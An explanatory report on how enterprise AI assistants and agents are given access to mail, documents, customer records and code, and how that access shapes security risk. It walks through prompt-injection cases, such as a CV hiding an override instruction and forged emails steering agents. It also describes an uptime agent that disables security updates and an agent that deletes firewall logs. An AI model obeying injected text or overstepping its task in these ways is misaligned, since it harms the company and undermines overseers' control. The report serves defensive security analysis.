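# Are companies giving one AI assistant access to many workplace systems, or keeping separate agents?

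## What it means for one assistant to hold access to many systems

Companies keep their working information in many separate systems, such as email, shared documents, customer databases, accounting software and code repositories. Since 2024, software vendors have sold AI assistants that connect to several of these at once. An assistant is a general AI system that employees use for many kinds of work. The same vendors also sell agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over several steps to reach a goal. An assistant may itself be an agent, but many agents are function-specific, each serving one job or department, such as invoice processing or sales. A company can give one assistant access to nearly everything or keep separate agents with a few permissions each, and it is not obvious which approach companies are moving towards.

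Giving one agent access to many systems matters because the agent can use all of that access, even when an attacker has hijacked it or it pursues an aim its owner never intended. In joint guidance announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They give the example of an invented company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of that access. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

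The agencies advise against ever granting an agent broad or unrestricted access, but the commercial argument favors broad access. Kurian (2025), the head of Google's cloud business, wrote in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* that "an agent is only as good as its context." An assistant that can see a customer's complaint but not the contract or the unpaid invoice will give poor advice about what to do next. Both points are sound, but they conflict over how much access an agent should have.

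### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

An assistant reaches another system through a connector, which is software that lets it read from that system or act in it. A synced connector copies the system's content into an index that the assistant searches. The company then has a second copy of its data, and the index has to reproduce the access rules of the original. A federated connector keeps no index and queries the system at the moment of the request, so the system can check each request itself.

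Until late 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product with a data source. Ten products and thirty sources could need 300 connectors. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a common standard that needs only one implementation for each product and each source, or 40 in this example. The company published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard in November 2024, with ready-made software for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

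MCP has three parts. The host is the application that the employee uses. A server is a program that connects to one system, such as a file store or a database, and offers its functions as tools. The host creates a client for each server to connect the two. The programmer Simon Willison explained on launch day, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), that each server can present a list of tools to the model, which can then make calls to the server. These calls are short, and the example in the release post for the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names a tool, "search", and one argument, "otters". The server runs the search and returns the result, and the host adds it to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next step. The model may then call another tool on another server.

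Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls anything that passes between servers. It also combines what they return, so if an assistant has five servers, its model may receive data from all five even though no server receives another's data directly. MCP therefore does not determine whether a company consolidates access, since the company can use it to connect one assistant to fifty systems or fifty agents to one system each.

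To make these calls, an agent also needs a grant, which is permission to read or act in a given system. MCP relies mainly on OAuth, an existing authorisation standard, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST. OAuth gives software a token, or digital pass, which the receiving system checks before it acts.

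### Reading, writing and whose rights apply

Permission to read data differs from permission to change something. Microsoft tells developers that an application that only reads data should be authorised only to read it. Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface to an organisation's mail, files, calendars, chats and directory, has one permission for reading mail and another for sending it. An assistant can summarise an inbox with the first, but it needs the second to write to customers in an employee's name. Permission to make payments is more serious still, because the money leaves the company. Permission to run code is hard to limit because a program can do whatever its machine and stored credentials allow, so this one permission may amount to several. Vendors tend to announce that an assistant "connects to" a system, which could mean any of these.

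Reading is not harmless either. It is how confidential material enters the model's context, and how an outsider's text does.

The reach of a grant also depends on whose rights the agent uses. Under delegated access it uses those of the employee it serves. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* works through the case of Alice, who opens a file with some application. The file service makes two checks: whether the application has permission to read files on Alice's behalf, and whether Alice herself may read this file. If either check fails, so does the request. What the agent can do is thus the intersection of two sets:

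effective access = (what the application may do) ∩ (what the user may do)

Alternatively, software can have access under its own account, with no user present, so a user's own permissions no longer limit what it can reach. Microsoft's example is a permission named Files.Read.All. As a delegated permission, it lets the software open only the files that the signed-in user could open. When an administrator grants it to the application itself, the software can open every file in the organisation. In Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access*, a small script needs permission to send mail so that it can notify a team about new reports. By default, that permission lets the script send mail as any user in the company, although an administrator can restrict it to particular mailboxes.

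Vendors have begun to offer agent identities, which are accounts designed for agents, each with its own permissions and activity log. In Microsoft's version, each identity derives from a shared template and can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. A company might run five copies of a sales agent for different regions and sizes of customer, each with a separate identity, and an administrator can still disable all five with one action. Organisations with many agents need an agent registry, a management system that lists the agents and their permissions.

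Microsoft distinguishes assistive agents, which act for a signed-in user with delegated permissions, from autonomous agents, which run in the background under their own identity. A separate identity makes an agent's actions easier to trace and its permissions easier to revoke, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the agent's access, which can range from one mailbox to every file in the company.

### Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

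Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the system complies, the candidate has directed the company's software without needing an account or password.

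SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also passed off data as instructions. Programmers have largely beaten it because a database can keep the two strictly apart. A language model can't do this because it predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, in which the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV arrive as the same kind of thing. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or by marking which text is data, but David C argues that these measures may never eliminate the attacks. He advises designers to plan for the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

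He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule were strictly applied, an assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose its access to finance and customer records for the rest of that task. This is good security, but it removes much of the reason for buying an assistant that combines mail with other systems.

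A misaligned agent can cause harm without an attacker, by meeting its target in a way nobody wanted. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an agent whose task is to maximize a system's uptime, and which turns off security updates because they require a restart. Filters that look for hostile text would not help, since there is none. Withholding permission to change the update settings would have prevented this. Limiting access is one of the few precautions that work against both attacks and misalignment, whatever their relative likelihood.

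### Five things a company can merge separately

A vendor that calls its product unified may have merged any of five things: the interface (the screen or chat window where employees type), the model (the trained system that produces the answers), the memory (what the system keeps from earlier tasks and uses in later ones), the identity (the account under which the system acts), and the grants (the system's permissions).

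Only the last of these directly determines what an agent can touch, but the others also matter. Two agents that run on the same model can probably be tricked in the same ways, but neither gains the other's access. Shared memory is riskier because an instruction that an attacker planted while one agent was reading mail could resurface when another is working on invoices, even if their grants never overlapped. Agents that share an identity also tend to share grants, because permissions usually attach to accounts, and investigators can't tell from the log which agent acted.

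Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, illustrates how one interface can serve agents with separate access grants. Slack markets itself as a "front door" to Claude, ChatGPT, coding agents and Salesforce's own agents, and advertises that customers can switch models without changing the interface. It also states that actions on Salesforce data respect existing Salesforce permissions. Suppose a company puts two agents in Slack, a coding agent with access to the code repository and a sales agent with access to customer records. Employees see one window and might well say in a survey that the company uses a single AI tool. But if a bug report containing malicious instructions hijacks the coding agent, the attacker does not gain the sales agent's access to customer records.

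Even so, the separation depends on how the company sets up its agents. Slack promotes its channels as shared context, where agents post their output and other agents can read it. If the sales agent reads the channel where the coding agent writes, the attacker's text can pass from the coding agent to the sales agent.

### A worked example with five systems

Suppose a company has five systems: mail, documents, customer records, finance and code. There is a route from one system to another when something an agent reads in the first can affect what it does in the second. The risk depends on the route's direction. A route from mail to finance lets a forged invoice in someone's inbox trigger a payment, while a route from finance to mail lets confidential figures leave the company in a message.

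An agent with access to all five systems has 5 × 4 = 20 routes from one system to another, because a route can start in any of the five and end in any of the other four. In general, an agent with access to *n* systems has *n* × (*n* − 1) routes. Five isolated agents with access to one system each have none.

| Arrangement | Routes between systems |
|---|---|
| One agent with all five grants | 20 |
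| One agent for mail, documents and customer records; another for finance and code | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Five isolated agents | 0 |
| Five agents, where only the mail agent can call the finance agent | 2 |
| Five agents, each able to call any other | 20 |

The number of routes from one system to another grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Connecting a sixth system to the single agent adds ten routes, for a total of 30, whereas adding a sixth isolated agent adds none. Restricting write access also helps. If the single agent can read all five systems but can change or send things only in mail, only four routes end in an outward action, one from each of the other systems into mail, though those are still the routes by which secrets leave the company.

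Separate agents lose much of their advantage in the last two rows of the table. An agent often starts or calls another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of a task. In larger set-ups, an orchestrator decides which tools or agents to call for a request. Google and other companies have developed a standard for exchanges between agents, the Agent2Agent Protocol, which Kurian presents as a companion to MCP. Allowing one agent to call another creates two routes, one for the request and one for the answer. If every agent can call every other and passes along whatever text it has, all 20 routes exist again, even though no agent holds more than one grant.

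How much a hijacker gains from this depends on what the agents accept from one another. A finance agent that accepts only an invoice number and an amount is much harder to manipulate than one that accepts a paragraph of instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries where one agent passes work to another. They also acknowledge that when several agents contribute to a mistaken payment, the record is fragmented and it becomes difficult to establish which of them went wrong.

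The count is a crude measure because it gives every route the same weight, though a thief would clearly prefer some to others. A count of zero also doesn't mean there is no risk, since a hijacked mail agent with no access to other systems can still forward the chief executive's emails.

### How delegated access changes the picture

There are 20 routes only if the agent has full use of all five systems, which hardly any session would have under delegated access. With the same product and the same five connectors, a junior clerk with rights to mail and some shared documents gets an assistant with two routes, while a finance director who also works in customer records and the accounts gets one with twelve. Within each system, the assistant can access only what the employee is allowed to see, so the clerk's assistant cannot open the director's mail and no single session reaches the whole organisation.

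Delegated access works well against one kind of misuse, in which a person with few rights gets a powerful system to act for them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In an example from the joint guidance, an update agent can write to any file on the company's devices. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent had had only that person's rights, the deletion would have failed.

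Delegated access gives weaker protection against prompt injection. If the assistant reads a stranger's email in the finance director's session, instructions in that email can make it use the director's access rights. Those rights cover a whole job, though the current task may need very few of them. One hostile message sent to every employee could also take effect in hundreds of sessions at once, each with different access. Delegated access also suits only work with a signed-in user. For unattended jobs, Microsoft points developers to application-only access, which it describes as broader and more powerful in most cases.

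Standards bodies have not settled how to draw these limits. Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The second question arises only when the agent has broad access. An employee might be allowed to see every document behind an answer, yet the combination could reveal something the company meant only a few people to know.

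### What each kind of evidence can establish

Vendors' documents are the best source on what an administrator can grant, whose permissions an agent uses and what the default settings are. They do not show how many customers have turned a feature on.

Counts are closer to measuring use, but they often measure something related instead. According to Model Context Protocol, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month by July 2026. This is strong evidence that the standard has spread, but it doesn't show whether the typical assistant has two connectors or forty. Similarly, a company with a rising number of agents may also have one very powerful assistant. Researchers can survey companies directly, but the results depend on what respondents know and how they read the question. Someone who answers that the firm has consolidated its AI tools may mean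 that employees reach them through one screen, or that one vendor contract covers them.

Reports from named companies can detail which systems an agent reaches and under whose account, but each covers one organisation, usually one that is pleased with the result. Experiments can vary the number of agents while holding the task fixed, which helps show the consequences of each arrangement but not how common it is. A security incident proves that somebody could exploit a particular combination of grants, but known incidents don't establish a rate because companies do not disclose every one. The most direct evidence would be permission records from a large sample of companies, showing each agent's grants and the calls it may make to other agents, but companies have good security reasons not to publish those.

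## Microsoft 365 Copilot: access through Microsoft Graph and connectors

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant Microsoft sells with its office software, which includes Word, Excel, Outlook for mail, and Teams for chat and meetings. Companies that buy it normally already keep their mail, documents and calendars with Microsoft, so Copilot can get information from several systems before anyone adds a connector. Customer records, accounts and code are often in other products. Since Copilot launched in November 2023, Microsoft has given it access to more of these products, at first mainly to read data and more recently to change it.

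### One request, step by step

*Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*, by the analyst Sanfilippo, gives the example of an employee who asks Copilot to create a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. The ticket should cover the changes Jim outlined in his last email and be due by the next maintenance date. To create it, Copilot has to find the email, look up the date and write to another company's software.

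The employee types the request into a pane beside a document or into a chat window, and it goes to Copilot's orchestrator. Andrew Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* explains that the orchestrator identifies what information is missing, fetches it and uses the language model to produce an answer.

The model has no access to Jim's email until the orchestrator supplies it, because Microsoft does not train the model on its customers' data. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft avoids such training because it is expensive and may not respect permissions. A model trained on a company's mail might reveal a message to someone who isn't allowed to read it. If Copilot retrieves text for each request instead, it can leave out anything the user isn't allowed to see.

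Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot searches only data the employee can already access and adds relevant material to the prompt. Through Microsoft Graph it can draw on documents, emails, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts. It also uses what Microsoft calls the user's working context, such as the meeting the employee is in or last week's conversations. For the Jira request, it would search the mailbox for Jim's latest message and perhaps the calendar for the maintenance date.

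Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. After the model responds, Copilot may query Graph again. It also runs security, privacy and compliance checks and generates any commands the application needs. It then returns the result to the application, where the employee can review it.

To let Copilot Chat create the ticket, a company has to extend it with a plugin or an action connector, because it cannot write to outside systems by default, according to Microsoft's *Connectors overview*. Otherwise the employee would get the ticket's text and have to paste it into Jira.

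The access check in this sequence confirms only that the employee may read Jim's email. It does not check whether the email is safe to act on, so it does not protect against prompt injection, which researchers have shown can work against Copilot.

### Why old sharing mistakes come to light

Copilot's search uses delegated access. The application has permission to search nearly everything in Microsoft 365, so the employee's own permissions are almost the only limit on what it can search, and these are often broader than anyone intended.

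Suppose a personnel manager saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 and accidentally shared it with the whole company. Nobody noticed, because nobody knew the file existed or where to look. Years later, a colleague asks Copilot what people in her grade earn, and the answer cites the spreadsheet. Copilot can find the file without her knowing its title because its semantic index matches by meaning as well as by words. Every permission check passes because she has been able to open the file since 2019.

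Microsoft says that Copilot shows a user organisational data to which that user has "at least view permissions". It tells customers to make sure that the right people have access to the right content in services such as SharePoint, where companies store and share documents. This includes access held by people outside the company, for instance through Teams channels that two companies share. Microsoft is right that the fault lies in the permissions when Copilot shows people content they shouldn't see, but such content used to be partly protected by being hard to find, and a good search tool removes that protection.

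Correcting the permissions is the most thorough remedy, since it restricts both people and Copilot. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, a summary of guidance that Microsoft updated on 18 August 2026, describes other controls. Administrators decide which agents to allow and can review what data each one reaches. Sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential, and encryption also apply to the organisation's content, with some limitations for outside data that arrives through agents and connectors. In Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, administrators can decide how long to keep employees' prompts and Copilot's answers, and can search them, which helps an investigator find out who saw the salaries but doesn't prevent people from seeing them.

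None of these controls limits access to what the task needs, so the request about Jim's email runs in a session that may search the employee's whole mailbox.

### Synced and federated connectors

Copilot uses both connector types from the first section to access data outside Microsoft 365. The two types differ in ways that matter for security.

| | Synced connector | Federated connector |
|---|---|---|
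| Where the data lies | In a copy, indexed in Microsoft Graph | In the source system |
| Who connects it | An administrator, for the organisation | Each employee, once an administrator allows it |
| How permissions carry over | The index stores a list of who may see each item | The source system checks the employee's own rights |
| How current the answer is | As of the last synchronisation | Live |
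| Whether it can write | No, writing needs a separate plugin or action | No, writing needs a separate plugin or action |

Synced connectors came first and are far more numerous. Zhao (2026), in *Fueling New Experiences in Microsoft 365 Copilot with Expanded Copilot Connectors Catalog*, reported more than 100 in February 2026, including 35 that Microsoft released that month. They reach file stores such as Google Drive, customer records in Salesforce, business software from SAP and code on GitHub. In one of Zhao's examples, the head of a software team asks which high-risk code changes are awaiting approval and which of those are likely to be delayed, based on discussions in Teams and meetings. To answer, Copilot has to read a code repository and the team's conversations in the same session.

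The index keeps a copy of each access list, which connectors update by checking the source at intervals administrators can set. Someone who loses access to a document may therefore still find it through Copilot until the next check. For the initial set-up, the administrator must also supply credentials that can read everything the company wants to index. Ordinary employees never use that account, but anyone who stole its credentials could read all of that content.

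A federated connector avoids both problems. According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, employees sign in to the outside service with their own credentials, and the service enforces its own permissions on each request. Microsoft recommends this design for sensitive or fast-changing data.

Even a read-only connector, however, sends data to the outside provider. When an analyst asks the credit-rating company Moody's to compare two firms, the query contains their names. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, republished by the IT firm itelio as *Introducing Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026), customers who use connectors authorise Microsoft to send their data, including personal data, to third-party services. The systems engineer Tobias Asböck adds, in Topedia's *Federated Copilot Connectors will reach General Availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), that Microsoft's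 standard data protection terms do not cover data from these connectors. He advises companies to check their agreements with the outside providers before enabling the connectors.

### Connectors that are on unless someone turns them off

The federated connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft first offered them in Researcher, its Copilot agent for longer research tasks, and then extended them to the general chat. *Federated Copilot connectors* (Bhatia, 2026) announced their general availability on 5 May. Companies can also connect Copilot to their own MCP servers, which lets it reach internal systems for which Microsoft has no ready-made connector.

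Microsoft enables nine of its own connectors by default: Canva, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, HubSpot, Intercom, Linear, LSEG, Moody's and Notion. They cover design files, calendars, sales and support records, software projects, market data, credit ratings and shared notes. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) points out that later additions are also enabled by default. Only administrators can see a new connector for the first seven days. After that, employees get it unless administrators have disabled it or restricted it to certain groups.

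A connector that is "on by default" is available to employees, but Copilot cannot read anything through it until an employee signs in. Someone without a HubSpot account gains no access to HubSpot. But the default lets each employee decide whether to connect another system to the assistant, unless an administrator steps in.

Microsoft's statements conflict on who may use the connectors. Bhatia wrote that people using Copilot Chat without a paid licence could also use them, but Microsoft's deployment instructions require a Copilot licence for every user who queries a federated source.

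Companies could at first block all of these connectors with a typed command. Microsoft retired the command on 25 August 2026 and moved the setting to Agent 365, its agent registry, which now governs both agents and connectors. Companies that had already opted out therefore had to do so again. The notice in itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365* told administrators to review their settings before 5 October. Collab365's *Microsoft moves Copilot connector controls before October deadline* gives the date in Microsoft's later guidance as 20 October and warns that new connectors could become available at companies that let the old block lapse.

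Microsoft's *Federated Copilot Connectors* (2026), an entry in the company's public list of planned features, gives April as the connectors' release date for the worldwide service. A separate entry, which Microsoft (2026) published on 18 August, three months after Bhatia's announcement, still listed the connectors as "in development". That entry covers only the versions of Microsoft 365 for US government bodies and the Defense Department, with release due in September, so it does not mean that Microsoft delayed or withdrew the commercial release. On 5 May, though, "general availability" applied only to administrators, who could set up the connectors before employees could use them. Bhatia's footnote promised employees access in the coming weeks, and the notice that itelio copied expected the rollout to finish by late May.

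### Separate Copilots for sales, service and finance

Soon after releasing Microsoft 365 Copilot to businesses, Microsoft (2023) promised "one copilot experience that runs across all our surfaces". In the same post, it introduced two more Copilots, one for sales and one for customer service. A finance version followed in 2024. These products connected office software to the systems where each department keeps its records, which Microsoft 365 Copilot did not yet do without extra setup.

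In October 2025, Microsoft began including all three in the main Copilot licence, at $30 per user per month, but they remained separate products. Microsoft's release plan for 2026 still treats Copilot for Sales as a separate application that builds on the main Copilot and works with either Salesforce or Microsoft's rival product, Dynamics 365. On 29 October 2026, Microsoft published a post on "Microsoft Copilot for finance", which it described as purpose-built for finance teams.

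Microsoft was also adding narrower agents while it simplified the licence. In autumn 2025, Microsoft said it had launched more than a dozen agents in Dynamics 365 over the previous year, for sales, service, finance and supply chains. One of the newest, the Sales Close Agent, can complete simple sales by itself. At its Ignite conference that November, Microsoft (2025) announced another, the Sales Development Agent, which finds and pursues potential customers. In the same announcement, Microsoft called Copilot the employee's "window into agents", which fits the products well because Copilot gave employees one place to reach a growing number of agents.

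In March 2026, Microsoft announced that its sales and customer service applications, along with programs customers had built themselves, would appear as agents inside Copilot's chat, a change it called an "interface layer shift". A salesperson can now work with customer records without leaving the chat, though the sales application is still a separate program with its own permissions.

### A sales agent with access to mail, meetings and chats

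Cole (2026), in *Microsoft Just Put Agentic AI Inside Every Sales and Service Conversation*, reported the general availability of two of these agents, Sales Agent and Service Agent, in July 2026. Sales Agent retrieves a customer's history while the seller is in Outlook, Dynamics 365 or a Teams call. According to CXM (2026), the agent can then record the customer's objections and the agreed next steps in the customer database. Service Agent summarises a case and drafts the follow-up email, which a person always approves.

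From 1 August, Microsoft also let companies give Sales Agent access to mail, meetings and chats through Graph. According to the Microsoft notice that itelio reposted, the agent combines these with customer records to give a complete picture of a seller's dealings with a customer. It can use only what that seller has permission to see.

This is useful for a seller. A customer record might list a $200,000 deal with no recent activity, while an email from that morning shows that the buyer has lost her budget. But the agent can now read mail, meetings, chats and customer records, and write to at least one of them. In the first section's terms, mail, meetings and chats are each a route into the customer database. Mail is the most exposed route because anyone can email a seller. A buyer could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to record a discount that nobody had agreed to.

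Sales Agent therefore has a narrow job but fairly broad access. A company could replace a general assistant with ten such agents and still leave most of its systems connected through them. Counting function-specific agents without checking their permissions would give a misleading impression of how well the company had separated access.

### Cowork and the move from answers to actions

Copilot's chat mostly answers questions. In March 2026, Microsoft announced Cowork, a part of Copilot that takes on whole tasks. The employee describes the outcome, and Cowork carries out the steps and returns finished work. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* calls it "the execution layer for Microsoft 365". IT-Online's *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), which carries an account by the Microsoft executive Jared Spataro, gives examples including a customer briefing and the documents for a financial close,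 in which a company finalises its accounts for a period.

Such tasks involve more systems than a typical question does, and they may require changes to records. HANDS ON tek's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork* describes a preview in May in which plugins let Cowork read from Dynamics 365 and Microsoft's data-analysis products and, where supported, write to them. Microsoft began releasing Cowork worldwide the following month, according to Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Change Digest* (2026). Customers need a Copilot licence and also pay for usage. Employees cannot use Cowork until an administrator sets up usage billing, so many licence holders may not have access.

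Microsoft's main safeguard is human approval. In *Turning Copilot into a system of action*, which introduces the Dynamics 365 plugins for Cowork, the company promises that work is "gated by human approval before anything is written back". This should stop obvious attacks, such as an instruction to delete a customer's record, but it is weaker against plausible errors. An employee who approves a changed delivery date can see the new date, but may not know that it came from a forged email among forty genuine ones. People also approve changes less carefully when they have to do it many times a day.

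In September 2026, Microsoft announced a new version of the Copilot app that brought these functions together. A page called Home combines Chat and Cowork, and opens Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside Copilot. Code builds small programs from a description in ordinary language. Autopilot is an agent that keeps working while the employee is away. It has its own account, unlike Chat, which uses the employee's access rights. According to Infobae's *Cuando la inteligencia artificial deja de esperar instrucciones* (2026), Spataro said users would soon no longer need to choose a mode. They would state the result they wanted, and Copilot would pass the work to Chat, Cowork or Code.

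An employee who opens Cowork knows that she is delegating a task that may change records. If the software routes prompts automatically, the same prompt could produce either an answer or a series of actions, and she may learn which only when a request for approval appears.

### What Microsoft joined at Ignite 2026

Microsoft presented the combined product at Ignite, held in San Francisco from 17 to 20 November 2026. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Copilot "the new operating system for work" and said it brought Chat, Cowork, Code and Autopilot into one experience, according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*. He also said that "apps are just plugins to Copilot". On this view, employees work in the assistant, and the sales database and accounting program supply it with data and functions.

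Davis (2026) reported in *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration* that new plugins connect Copilot to Dynamics 365 and Salesforce. The Salesforce connection matters more because Salesforce competes with Microsoft and holds many companies' customer records. However, the connection was only a preview, with more than 38 ready-made sales skills (reusable sets of instructions for a type of task), according to NEX Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026).

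Home was generally available, as were Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) noted that Workspaces, where several people and agents share a project, was open only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. The Today feature, which gathers an employee's mail, appointments and tasks into a daily briefing, was in private preview. Most companies could therefore have the single starting point by the end of November, but not yet all the connections and shared spaces Nadella described.

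### Work IQ and Microsoft IQ

Microsoft has been building a common source of information about each company for these products to share. It introduced Work IQ at Ignite in 2025 and described it as having three parts: data, memory and inference. The data is the content of emails, files, meetings and chats. The memory covers an employee's style, preferences, habits and working relationships. Inference combines the two to make connections and suggest what to do next, including which agent to use.

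Work IQ has since grown beyond office documents. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists customer accounts and sales opportunities among the work data Work IQ supplies. Developers can also connect their own agents to Work IQ, and Microsoft says the connection respects existing permissions and sensitivity labels.

Microsoft IQ, the wider platform, includes Fabric IQ, which links Copilot to a company's business data and the reports built on it, as ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Unveils New Copilot With Home, Code And Autopilot Features* (2026) reported in September. Microsoft presented more of the platform at Ignite, where it combined Work IQ and Fabric IQ with Foundry IQ and Web IQ. According to ENTER.CO's *Microsoft transforma Copilot con agentes autónomos y GPT-6.2* (2026), the platform is meant to let companies combine their data, including data from outside applications,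 and make it available to different agents.

This complicates the choice between one assistant and many agents. A company on Microsoft IQ could run a hundred function-specific agents that all draw on the same pool of information. Their separation would then depend much more on what the platform lets each one retrieve than on how many there are. With a central layer, administrators can set the rules in one place instead of a hundred, but a mistake in those rules would affect every agent that relies on them.

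### Which of the five things Microsoft has merged

Microsoft has gone furthest toward a single interface. An employee can reach chat, delegated tasks, documents and business applications from Home, although Copilot still appears inside Outlook, Teams and the other programs.

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses several models. Excel users have been able to choose between models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025, and a feature called Copilot Auto now selects a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost, so employees no longer have to choose.

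Copilot and a company's own agents partly share memory, because both can draw on the same context through Work IQ. Workspaces goes further by giving several people and their agents a shared context. Text planted by an attacker could also enter that context.

Chat and the federated connectors act with the employee's permissions, while each Autopilot has its own account. Microsoft says its registry already lists more than 50 million agents.

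Microsoft has not merged permissions across a company either, and no employee gains rights to a system by using Copilot. But the software can now use more of the access an employee already has. In 2023, a sales manager with the main Copilot could ask about her mail and documents. By November 2026, with the right plugins and her approval, Copilot could also change the customer records she had always been allowed to edit. Her own rights may be the same, but a hijacked session could now do more with them.

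## Other vendors' assistants that connect across workplace systems

Microsoft had a head start with Copilot because many companies already kept their mail and documents on its servers. Google has the same advantage at companies that use Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Docs and Drive. OpenAI and Anthropic hold few of their customers' working records, so their assistants need connectors to reach nearly everything. Slack and Workday each hold one valuable kind of record (chat and personnel data, respectively) and have extended their assistants to other systems.

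| Product | What it reaches | What it can change | Whose rights it uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Enterprise | Workspace, Microsoft 365, Slack, Salesforce, SAP, databases | Workspace content, in a private preview announced in April 2026 | Existing permissions apply | On sale since October 2025 |
| Google's Gemini agent | The above plus ServiceNow, code repositories and files on the employee's computer | Documents, mail and code, among others | Its own identity as a coworker, less clear as a personal assistant | Closed preview in October 2026 |
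| ChatGPT with connected apps | Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive, GitHub, Outlook, Gmail and others | Files and messages, where the app and administrator allow it | Mostly the employee's | On sale |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Tools the agent's builder selects | Spreadsheets, email, calendars, tickets, customer records | The builder sets the controls | On sale |
| OpenAI's Dots | More than 4,000 apps, plus a browser and a cloud computer | Nearly anything in those, subject to approval rules | The employee's connected apps and saved logins | On sale, and on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise |
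| Anthropic's Claude with Cowork | Connected systems and chosen folders on the employee's computer | Files in those folders, and systems whose connectors allow changes | The employee's | Research preview at launch in January 2026 |
| Slackbot | Slack, plus other systems through MCP | Whatever the connected tools allow | The employee's | On sale since January 2026 |
| Workday's Sana Self-Service Agent | Workday and other knowledge sources | Everyday personnel and finance tasks | Its own identity when run inside Gemini Enterprise | In Google's agent gallery since April 2026 |

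### Google's path from search to a universal agent

Google launched Agentspace in December 2024 to let employees search their company's data and start agents from one place. Gemini Enterprise succeeded it in October 2025, with Agentspace becoming one part of the new platform, according to El Español's *Gemini Enterprise es oficial* (2025). Gemini Enterprise launched with connectors for Box, Confluence, GitHub, Jira, Microsoft Teams and Salesforce. The Decoder's *Google launches Gemini Enterprise as a response to Microsoft Copilot* gave starting prices of $21 per user per month for smaller teams and $30 for larger organisations.

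Google's Thomas Kurian explained in an interview, *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian on Gemini Enterprise* (Kantrowitz, 2025), that an agent doing financial analysis for a chief financial officer has to look up results in the accounting system and contracts in Microsoft Office. It also has to respect permissions, so that it doesn't publish what it finds to the whole company. He also said organisations worried about having "a million agents" and no central place to manage what each was allowed to do. Google has thus sold Gemini Enterprise both as one place to ask questions and as a way to control a large number of agents.

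Gemini Enterprise at first read data from other systems more than it changed it. In April 2026, Google Workspace announced that customers would be able to take action in Workspace from the Gemini Enterprise app, starting with a private preview. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Google also let administrators connect the app to their own tools through MCP, and that the app follows existing permissions in the systems it searches.

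On 8 October 2026, Google announced an agent named Gemini. Kurian (2026), in *Gemini at Work 2026*, called it "a single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, handles office tasks, creates media, and writes and runs code. JC's *Google Cloud apresenta o Gemini Agent* (2026) lists its connections, which include Workspace, Microsoft Office, Teams, Slack, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Jira, code repositories, files on the employee's own computer and four database products. The agent runs in Google's cloud and keeps one memory across every device and application. A task can continue for days after the employee closes her laptop. The agent chooses a model for each task, currently from Google's Gemini family or Anthropic's Claude.

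kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника* (2026) relays an example in which a manager emails an employee to ask for a presentation with current project data. Google's software recognises the email as a task and offers to pass it to the agent with one click. This saves the employee some typing, but it also turns someone else's text into a proposed instruction. If an outsider can get a forged request to the stage where the software makes this offer, the only remaining safeguard is the employee reading it carefully before she clicks.

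Google is less clear about whose permissions its agent uses. JC reports that a company can create a coworker agent that acts under its own identity instead of the employee's, which implies that the personal assistant acts under the employee's. But according to the same announcement, every agent has its own identity, and the audit trail attributes actions to the agent, not a person. Both could be true if the personal assistant is logged under its own name but uses the employee's permissions. This matters to administrators because only using the employee's permissions would guarantee that a junior clerk's assistant can't open a director's files.

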